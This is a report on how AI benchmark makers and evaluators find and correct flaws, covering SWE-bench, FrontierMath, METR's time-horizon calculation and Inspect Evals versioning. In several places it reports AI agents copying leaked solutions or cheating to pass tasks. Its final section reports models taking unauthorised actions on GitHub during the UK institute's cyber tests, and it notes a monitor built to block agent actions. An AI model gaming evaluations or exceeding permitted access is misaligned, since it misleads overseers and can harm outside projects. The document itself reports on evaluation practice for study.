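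Under the framework, whoever deprecates a benchmark should publish a report that identifies the affected version, gives the evidence, sets a timetable and names any alternatives. They should also directly contact users whose evaluations may no longer be valid in critical settings. When a government body or industry panel makes the decision, the benchmark's developers can appeal. The appeals process needs at least a contact person, a timeline and the option of proposing partial deprecation instead. The paper also recommends that a board of independent experts take part.

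An appeal can turn a withdrawal into a repair. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a safety institute urgently deprecates a university group's test of whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals, and tells the group only afterwards. The group appeals and adds the data sources and compounds the institute asks for. The institute then changes its notice to recommend the new version.

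The paper also includes two sample notices that describe real benchmark flaws but use invented dates and decisions. Under the first, users of the original SWE-bench must move to SWE-bench Verified by November 2025, and older results are no longer valid for comparison. Under the second, which covers a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, users are asked to reassess old results without the affected tasks. The first notice's advice would soon have been outdated, because OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

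### SWE-bench Verified: a repair that wore out

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs a reported problem with the code change that fixed it. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. That fix is graded using tests from the project, which the model is not shown. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the fix has broken nothing else.

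Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each task. According to figures that San Joaquin and colleagues quote, the review flagged 38.3% for vague problem descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI repaired the benchmark by removing bad tasks rather than rewriting them. It filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and released a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

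Verified became a standard item in announcements of new models, but it lasted only 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

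The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which accepts only one way of solving the problem. In one task, the model must change Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams show labels called type hints. The original programmer's fix included a new function named get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. The problem description doesn't mention this function, so a correct fix fails if it has no function with that name. Another 18.8% of the tasks had wide tests, which check for things that aren't in the description. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one code change fixed three problems with the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

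The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject correct fixes, since o3 solved them consistently. Some may have tests that accept wrong fixes, and an audit of failures tends to miss such tests.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading score of 80.9% was already close to that. But OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved although they seemed almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, which suggests that the release notes were in its training data.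 On a task like this, a model that has memorized the answer scores higher than an equally skilled model that hasn't.

To find out how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try to elicit details, and other models judged how much the answers revealed and whether GPT-5 had disclosed that information itself. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. For one task, Gemini gave details of both when GPT-5 had supplied only the task's identification number.

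Contamination ruled out another repair. Deleting the 82 flawed tasks would have left 418 fairer ones, but their solutions would still have been public. Removing leaked items, as San Joaquin and colleagues suggest, doesn't help when every item comes from public code that developers use for training.

By then, little could be learned from a Verified score. Under the score formula, a model at 80.9% might have passed anywhere from 77% of the 418 other tasks, if it passed all of the flawed ones, to 97%, if it passed none. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until something better appeared.

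### SWE-bench Pro: a recommendation withdrawn

Scale AI, which supplies data for AI development, designed Pro to be more realistic than its predecessor, with longer tasks. OpenAI recommended it mainly because it seemed less contaminated. When GPT-5 questioned models about Pro, they revealed less, and none reproduced a complete fix word for word. The February announcement mentions no comparable review of Pro's tests, although Pro draws its tasks from the recorded history of software projects, much as SWE-bench does.

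OpenAI published such a review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and past model attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This procedure classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

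Many of the flaws had also appeared in Verified. OpenAI now called narrow tests "overly strict" and blamed wide tests on underspecified prompts. It also found misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

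The July review also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers and the agents differed most on this flaw. The engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so any flaws the filter missed in them remain uncounted.

OpenAI then retracted its recommendation, but it could not withdraw the benchmark, which belongs to Scale AI. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models, but did not offer a cleaned subset or a replacement. In principle, engineers could repair most of Pro's flaws by adding missing requirements to descriptions, loosening strict tests or writing more tests. But OpenAI traces the flaws to the source material. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution,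 so new tasks from the same source will probably have the same faults.

### How can a model pass a broken task?

The best score on the same 731 Pro tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been 70%.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, 249 tasks were broken and 482 were sound, so even a model that passed every sound task would have needed to pass 105 broken ones, or 42% of them, to reach that score. By the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, it would have needed to pass 56, or 28%. The pass rate on broken items, r in the score formula, was therefore at least 0.28 or 0.42, depending on the count, and higher if the model failed any sound task. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 90% of the sound ones would have needed to pass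 58% of the broken ones.

Lenient tests can explain only some of these passes. They were the main flaw in about 69 tasks by the engineers' count and 30 by the agents', so at least 36 passes by the first count and 26 by the second were on tasks with a different main flaw. A model might pass such a task by guessing a hidden requirement or remembering it from training. Some reviewers may also have called a task broken when it was only unfair, and a model can still pass an unfair task.

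Models could also copy the answer. In May 2026, the company Datacurve launched a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, together with an audit of Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the audit found each project's full history, including the change that solved the task, in the packaged environments where agents attempted Pro's tasks. This flaw is easier to repair than a bad test because one change to the set-up protects every task. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a patch that hides the project's history and blocks access to GitHub, but warns that the official copies may still be vulnerable.

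A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, as long as "broken" means that a pass or a fail is weak evidence of the model's ability. Such a model could have passed anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound tasks, so OpenAI's finding does not imply that Pro scores were too low.

By the same arithmetic, broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points by which the best score on Pro rose. At least 27 points came from sound tasks, so the pass rate on those tasks must have risen by at least 39 percentage points. Copying could explain some of that rise, since the loophole applied to sound tasks too. If there was no copying, Pro still showed that models had improved greatly, but it could not reliably rank two models that were a few points apart.

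### FrontierMath: a repair of four problems in ten

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, that a program can check. The designers wanted models to have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20 problems. They promised further reviews and more rewards for people who reported errors.

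That estimate was far too low, as the true figure was at least 42%. Almost a year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original error rate at 7%. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious.

Few outsiders could have noticed, because Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret to prevent contamination. Even the public samples received little scrutiny. A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, reports a nonsensical formula in the first sample problem. Its author found the mistake in five minutes, but apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since publication. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake but thought that models had understood the intended question. Epoch then fixed the mistake.

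Epoch's low estimate of the error rate also affected its conclusions about models. In October 2025, it pooled all its past runs and found that models had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once. It estimated that unlimited further runs would raise this to at most 70%. It attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30 to errors and the other 20 to problems that models at the time couldn't solve. But errors were about four times as common as Epoch had assumed, so they could account for all 30 points. They may account for fewer, since models can sometimes solve a flawed problem, but Epoch's estimate of 20 points for problems beyond the models' ability is no longer supported.

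On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Like a journal's expression of concern, the notice let readers know not to rely on the scores, a month before Epoch knew which problems were wrong.

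Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. It removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, and five of the 300 in the other tiers. The research-level problems in Tier 4 thus seem to have been harder to repair, though not more likely to be wrong, since 38% of them needed correction or removal, compared with 43% of the rest. The page still links to version 1.

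Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the repair raised scores "across the board" but left the rankings similar. A model that solves a problem correctly will almost never give the wrong answer in the key, and it can't easily guess that answer. In the score formula, r is therefore close to zero for every model on problems with wrong keys, and the reported score is close to (1 − b)p. Errors of this kind shrink all scores by the same proportion, so correcting them raises the scores without changing the order. On Pro, a model could pass a broken task by remembering, copying or exploiting a lenient test. Models probably differ in how often they do these things, so errors there could also change the order.

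The repair also revealed that FrontierMath has little room left to distinguish better models. On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch has since introduced a benchmark with no answer key that could contain errors. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that it consists of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. The problems are stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and models must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. The remaining risk is that someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly.

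### Why one test was repaired and two were not

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 731 in the public part | 350 |
| What reviewers examined | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | The whole set, with AI help |
| Flawed items found | About 82 (16%) | 200 to 249 (27–34%) | 147 (42%) |
| Are the items public? | Yes | Yes | Only 12 |
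| Who acted | OpenAI, which made this version | OpenAI, as a user | Epoch AI, the maker |
| Outcome | OpenAI stopped reporting scores | OpenAI retracted its recommendation | Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12 |

FrontierMath had many errors, but correcting an answer or a faulty condition in one problem doesn't affect the others. Most of the problems had also been kept secret. Epoch controlled the benchmark, so it could change the problems and run the models again. OpenAI had made Verified and could have edited it, but could not undo models' exposure to it. The organisation that found the flaws in Pro had to rely on another to correct them.

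Maintainers can repair software tests if they are willing and have enough people. Version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, kept all 66 tasks and corrected graders that had rejected valid solutions. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis, which uses Terminal-Bench in an index of coding agents, applied the new graders to work saved from earlier runs. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt keeps its old score only if the new graders can't mark it or if the change is due to random variation between grading runs. Saving agents' work lets evaluators correct old scores without paying for new runs.

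### Auditors with something to gain

OpenAI competes on the tests it audited, and the timing of its July retraction attracted suspicion. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, a day before the company released its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A rival held the top score on Pro. Wombatech's web page on Pro results lists 80.3% as Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news item whose headline begins "Double standards?!", relays the complaint that OpenAI changed the exam paper as soon as another rival, Grok 4.5, had overtaken it.

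The timing is poor evidence that the findings were wrong. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, and OpenAI is unlikely to have organised and completed those 1,430 reviews in the few days after Grok 4.5 took the lead, though it could still choose when to publish. The engineers made their own judgment of each task before seeing the automated filter's report, and they were stricter than OpenAI's agents. In February, the first example of contamination that OpenAI described was from its own GPT-5.2.

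Others had also criticised Pro before OpenAI did. According to the news digest goargulaainews.web.app (2026), Datacurve's audit in May found that Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time in the samples reviewed. OpenAI also found that Pro's tests err in both directions. But Datacurve had an interest too, because flaws in Pro gave people a reason to use DeepSWE instead.

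Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in June, about three weeks before OpenAI did. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied the solution from a project's history. The firm replaced its Pro-based test with DeepSWE, and OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points. That put it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, at 73, and just behind the same agent with Fable 5, at 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Removing Pro therefore helped OpenAI even when another firm made the decision. This benefit doesn't make the removal wrong, especially if rivals had gained from copying.

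A company's self-interest is more likely to affect which tests it audits than what it finds in them. Suppose each of five companies closely examines only the benchmarks on which it trails. Every flaw they report may be real, but flaws that favour the company with the largest audit budget will go uncorrected longest, because that company has no reason to look for them and its rivals can afford fewer audits. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong creates a similar bias, but in the selection of answers rather than whole benchmarks.

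Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all of these problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch held back so that it could test models on answers no developer had seen. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

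There is little sign that this arrangement slanted the repair. Anthropic's model ranked first after version 2, and Epoch published an error rate about eight times its first estimate, though this reflected badly on its own work. But Epoch needs written permission from OpenAI, whose models are scored on the benchmark, before it can show the commissioned problems to anyone else, including outside mathematicians who want to check the corrections.

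Scale AI had no formal way to contest OpenAI's verdict on Pro. The Decoder's account of the retraction includes no response from Scale AI, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention consulting the company or offering an appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues propose an appeals process, but it applies to deprecation by governments, industry panels and similar bodies. A developer that only withdraws its recommendation might not count as one of these, even if others adopted the test because of that recommendation.

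Disclosure would help no matter who does the audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail that includes the audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is the most useful for judging a conflict of interest. If OpenAI had published every model's score on the roughly 500 Pro tasks that its reviewers had not classed as broken, readers could have seen whether discarding the rest improved its own models' rankings.

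## How do safety institutes and independent evaluators correct their own results?

An evaluator that builds its own test, runs it and publishes the scores can correct a mistake without anyone's permission. METR owns its task suite, analysis code and chart of time horizons, so it could replace wrong estimates as soon as it had a fix. OpenAI could only stop recommending SWE-bench Pro, because Scale AI owned the test. But METR's control also means that it alone decides how serious a mistake is and how much to tell readers about it.

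### The penalty in METR's calculation

METR tests each AI agent on about 230 tasks, usually several times each. Every task has a length, which is the time skilled people needed for it or, where METR has no such timing, a researcher's estimate. METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier,

P(pass) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope.

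Until 3 March 2026, METR's program chose h and β by maximising

C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and β² is the mistaken penalty. Statisticians often use penalties to keep a model from fitting noise. This one pulled β towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that an agent does equally well on tasks of every length. METR's fix was to raise C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter.

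Some algebra shows how much a flatter curve can lengthen a strong agent's horizon. Suppose the results firmly establish one point on the curve: the agent passes a share q of tasks of length t₀. Solving the equation for h gives

h = t₀ × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

If an agent passes 75% of two-hour tasks, q/(1 − q) is 3, and lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.55 lengthens its horizon from 12.5 hours to 14.7. For a weak agent that passes only 25% of two-hour tasks, q/(1 − q) is one third, and the same change shortens the horizon from 19 minutes to 16. The program actually fits many points at once, but the direction is the same.

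METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed four times out of five. The formula is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h at 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, and a slope of 0.5 gives 45. The penalty therefore lowered 80% horizons. For the strong agent in the example, the longer h makes up for most of the loss, and the 80% horizon falls only from 74 minutes to 71. For the weak agent, h shrinks too, and its 80% horizon falls by almost a third. This fits METR's remark that the mistake had a larger effect on the 80% horizons of earlier models.

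The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed as the algebra predicts. In February 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The correction lowered the 50% horizon by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The implied slope rose from about 0.53 to about 0.60.

### A mistake smaller than the error bars

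A fall of up to 20% is small compared with METR's stated uncertainty. In January, METR published an estimate of 320 minutes for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that month that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

But error bars of this kind can't reveal such a mistake. To calculate them, METR's program repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the results, works out the horizon for each draw and reports the spread. Each of these calculations included the penalty, so all were biased in the same direction. The intervals show how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to use, and an error caused by the formula can fall within them and go unnoticed until someone checks the formula.

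The mistake exaggerated the pace of progress only slightly. METR put the horizon of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. From there to Opus 4.6 is 8.0 doublings with the old figure and 7.7 with the new one, so progress over those three years looked about 4% too fast. (This ignores the correction to GPT-4's own figure, which was smaller.)

Seventeen days after the fix, METR published a note by Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with the organisation. Barry suspected that if there was one clear mistake, there might be others, and tried a range of changes to the calculation. Several changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than the penalty had.

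| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| With the penalty | 14 h 30 min |
| Without the penalty | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Using one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |

(Each of the last four rows makes one change to the corrected calculation.)

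In the third row, giving the model extra passes shortens its horizon, which looks absurd but is again caused by the slope. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on trivial tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, and it crosses the 50% mark later. Replacing those failures with passes makes the curve steeper, and it crosses earlier. METR had removed one cause of overly flat curves, and Barry's test showed that another remained.

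Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. Using a single slope for all models gave the best predictions, so a penalty that pulled each model's slope towards the average would have been defensible, but METR's penalty pulled it towards zero.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. Barry stressed that the adjustment for noise is very uncertain. Leaving out the public tasks matters mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. Contamination could explain this, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspected the result merely showed how much a few tasks can matter.

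METR considered the penalty a mistake and the other choices reasonable, and it kept its existing method. The alternatives all gave results within the published intervals, but most lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so the headline figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

### What METR told its readers

METR disclosed the correction in pieces. The update log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which carries the chart, has one line for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." (Regularization is the technical term for such a penalty.) The line doesn't give the size or direction of the change, or the models it affected. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" among other publications and links to a post on X. The full explanation is in Barry's note, which METR published in a section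 for research updates that METR's *Notes* describes as "rough/unpolished".

METR was open about the mistake, but readers of the chart had to look elsewhere to learn how it affected the results. One more sentence in the log would have been enough, such as "50% horizons of recent models fall by up to 20%, and 80% horizons rise."

In its published explanations, METR does not say who spotted the mistake or when the penalty entered the code. The estimate for Opus 4.6 stood for 11 days, from 20 February to 3 March, but the penalty was probably much older. In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk (*The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*), METR's Beth Barnes explained that the penalty had made little difference while METR had plenty of data, and distorted the results only as models came close to passing everything. If it dates from the first time-horizon paper in March 2025, it lasted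 almost a year. It certainly remained after the release of Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, when METR revised its tasks, moved to new software and recalculated the results for 14 models.

Barnes's lesson was to always look at the data on a graph. That is good advice, but a graph might not have exposed this mistake, because the gap between 12 and 14.5 hours takes up less than 2% of the width of a logarithmic axis from one second to 20 hours. A more sensitive check would be to invent results for an imaginary agent with a horizon of exactly 12 hours and see whether the program returns 12.

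The same interview shows how a correction can turn into a new error. The host, Tim Scarfe, suggested that a fixed slope would raise the 50% horizons by about 35%. Barnes replied that the difference was small compared with the error bars, but didn't mention that Barry had found a decrease. The software company MindStudio then published a blog post with the error in its headline, *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*. The post also attributed the claim to Barnes's colleague David Rein and wrongly said that the penalty had made horizons too short.

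On 8 May 2026, when METR published an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This works like a partial deprecation, since METR still uses the method but tells readers not to trust it above that limit. On the same page, METR explains that it publishes an estimate once the model is public and it can stand behind the figure, but it gives no comparable rule for when and how it corrects one.

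### What outsiders could check

Anyone could have found the penalty, because METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), links to the analysis code and METR also publishes the results of its runs. But METR hasn't credited a finder, so the episode is not evidence that open code led to the discovery.

Open data did lead to useful criticism of other parts of the method. A forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted METR's results with a different statistical model, which allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It put 80% horizons at roughly a tenth of METR's figures. Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's curve already accounts for much of this variation, and Barry's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The critic withdrew a claim about what METR's method measures, and added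 older models to the analysis after Kwa pointed out that data for them existed. Barry corrected a comment after another reader noticed that it contradicted Barry's own plot. The size of the 80% horizon remained in dispute.

Outsiders can check METR's tasks much less easily than its arithmetic. Only about 15% of the tasks are public, because publishing them would risk contamination. The public data also give only an average human time for each task, not the individual timings, so the forum post had to treat those averages as exact. *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI publication *Transformer*, argues that METR's sample of timed people was too small and biased, a complaint that outsiders can't settle by rerunning the code.

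METR's revision of its own task suite shows that many faults can go unnoticed. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, or 40% in all. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, grading errors or tasks that agents could easily pass by cheating. Some changes only updated the estimate of how long a task takes people.

Estimates moved more after those task corrections than after the statistical one, but METR also added 73 tasks at the same time. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. To check whether new software had caused the changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The differences were modest, so METR attributed most of the change to the tasks and to chance. It did not run a similar comparison to separate the effect of the corrected tasks from that of the added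 ones.

METR could remove the penalty for every model, because that only required repeating a calculation on saved results. Changing the tasks required running the models again, and METR did this for only 14 of 33. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, and some were too old to work with the new system without major changes. Their estimates still come from the old tasks.

METR did not change the version number when it removed the penalty. Both figures for Opus 4.6, 14 hours 30 minutes and 11 hours 59 minutes, are Time Horizon 1.1 results, so someone who finds one of them in an article needs the date to know whether it is the corrected one.

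### Version numbers in the UK institute's library

The UK AI Security Institute has a rule for this problem in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run evaluations. It created the library with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that manages it. The library now has more than 200 tasks, each of which is a complete test rather than a single item. *Task Versioning* requires every task to carry a version such as 3-D.

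The number, N, goes up when a change could make new results incomparable with old ones, such as a bug fix that affects results, a change to the scoring, the data or the prompt, or a new setting that influences how the model behaves. For example, a new grader turns 3-D into 4-D. The letter, X, goes up when a change could break other people's scripts, so renaming a setting turns 3-D into 3-E. Neither part goes back down. Each evaluation also has a changelog, where maintainers must explain every new version.

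Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates its versioning system with MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions. On 19 February 2026, version 3-A removed a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised a time limit to six minutes. In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4, but GPT-5's 4.6-point lead may partly reflect the longer time limit.

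The guide offers two ways to make the comparison fair. Running GPT-4o again on version 4 gives 92.0% and cuts the lead to 3.5 points. Installing the old version and running GPT-5 on it gives 94.0%, a lead of 3.1 points. (The guide also advises treating differences within about two standard errors as noise, which would cover all three of these leads.)

Which method is better depends on why the version changed. If the maintainers only extended a time limit, the old version is still a valid test, and continuing a series by freezing it takes little work. If they fixed a grader that rejected correct answers, freezing the old version preserves the mistake, and the old and new scores will be comparable but wrong. It is then better to rerun the old models on the new version, if they are still available. When only the grader was wrong, an evaluator that has saved the models' answers can regrade them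 instead, as Artificial Analysis did with Terminal-Bench.

The number N goes up by one whether the maintainers correct an error (an erratum, in ISO's terms) or change a setting (an amendment). It also doesn't show whether old scores were too high or too low. Users have to read the changelog to find out what kind of change was made. The entry for version 3-A, for example, starts with "Bugfix".

Version numbers also depend on someone noticing the change. Evaluations rely on other people's software, and an update to that software can alter results while the version number stays the same. Arcadia Impact reported in a 2025 funding appeal that software conflicts had stopped some evaluations from working, and that evaluations can also start to behave differently without anyone noticing. Each run's log records the versions of the library and its underlying framework, which helps an investigator afterwards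 but doesn't alert anyone when results change.

Results can also become misleading when the model changes. Barry pointed out in online comments that the UK institute's first results for Claude Mythos Preview, like METR's, came from an early version that seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April 2026. METR labels its estimate "early". The UK institute later published results for both versions on some benchmarks, so readers could compare them.

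### What volunteers can and can't catch

Volunteers do much of the work on Inspect Evals. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week programmes in which one manager supervises five to ten engineers. Each engineer plans how to add a published benchmark to the library, and the manager and another volunteer review the plan. The volunteers then write the code and test each other's work in pairs. Automated tests check basic functions, and people read logs to confirm that a leading model or a human can complete the items.

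These checks are good at finding practical faults, such as a tool that doesn't work or a task that an agent can pass by cheating. Volunteers also compare scores with those of the original benchmark and investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common, often because the original researchers didn't publish their exact settings.

Comparing a copy of a benchmark with the original can't reveal errors in the original. If the original gives credit for empty answers, as the airline section of τ-bench did, a faithful copy will do the same and pass the check. A copy that happened to fix the problem would look wrong.

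Small samples weaken the comparison further. Volunteers run the whole benchmark when they can, but often stop after spending $100 or running 10–20% of the items. If five of a benchmark's 500 items make the grader crash, a random 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time, and a random 20% sample will miss them about 33% of the time.

Chance differences also make the 5% limit less reliable. If a model should score 70%, its score on 100 random items has a standard error of 4.6 points. With a limit of five percentage points, a perfect copy would fail the check more than a quarter of the time, and a copy that inflated scores by five points would pass about half the time.

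The checks also go out of date, because any update, including a correction, can introduce a new error. Abbas and colleagues wanted to automate the manual tests because, at the time, people had to repeat them after every update, which took a lot of effort. They also warned that a mistake in a widely used library could spread through the research community. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation built its version of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench from the one in Inspect Evals. If two institutes share code, agreement between their results is weaker evidence that both are right.

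Fixing known bugs takes paid staff as well as volunteers. For the autumn of 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the UK institute to fund three full-time posts, twice the existing number, and received funding for 1.2. Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, and estimated that it had less than two-thirds of the engineering time needed to meet its targets reliably. Private donors then gave $50,000. Arcadia had a reason to stress what it lacked because it was asking for money, but it had also collected detailed complaints from six staff members of the UK institute and two of the US centre. Some users didn't trust the library's evaluations and ran their own checks first, which duplicated work. The faults that came up included silent failures, which version numbers and changelogs can't record until someone notices them. In these cases, an evaluation produces a score although a tool was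 badly configured or the agent had cheated.

### When the fault lies in how the test was run

An evaluator's mistake can also affect people outside the test. On 4 August 2026, the UK institute disclosed that, during its cybersecurity evaluations, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The most serious incident involved a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute had deliberately run the tests with internet access and without the filters that normally block cyber misuse.

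The institute responded to the fault by declaring an incident, stopping the tests and sealing off the affected systems, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users. It also briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre. It looked beyond the run that prompted the response, reviewing 122 runs with seven models and finding 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

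In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the institute said its own design and evaluation choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", although it had not expected the models to go so far. Readers who know that both the models and the set-up contributed may be less likely to take the 19 actions as a measure of how models behave in ordinary use, or to dismiss them as an artefact of the test.

The security expert Bruce Schneier approved of the institute's lessons for the future and called it "a good group" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Whether the institute acted on those lessons is a better test than his approval, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. METR, which was working on the same problem, published a monitor in September that blocks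 individual actions by an agent during an evaluation, along with evidence that it works and the gaps in that evidence.

The UK institute's incident report and follow-up are far more detailed than METR's one-line entry, partly because the institute could hardly have kept the incident quiet. It affected outsiders, the authorities and the models' developers knew about it, and OpenAI issued its own statement on the same day. A miscalculated score rarely draws a complaint from anyone it harmed, even when a company or a government has relied on it.

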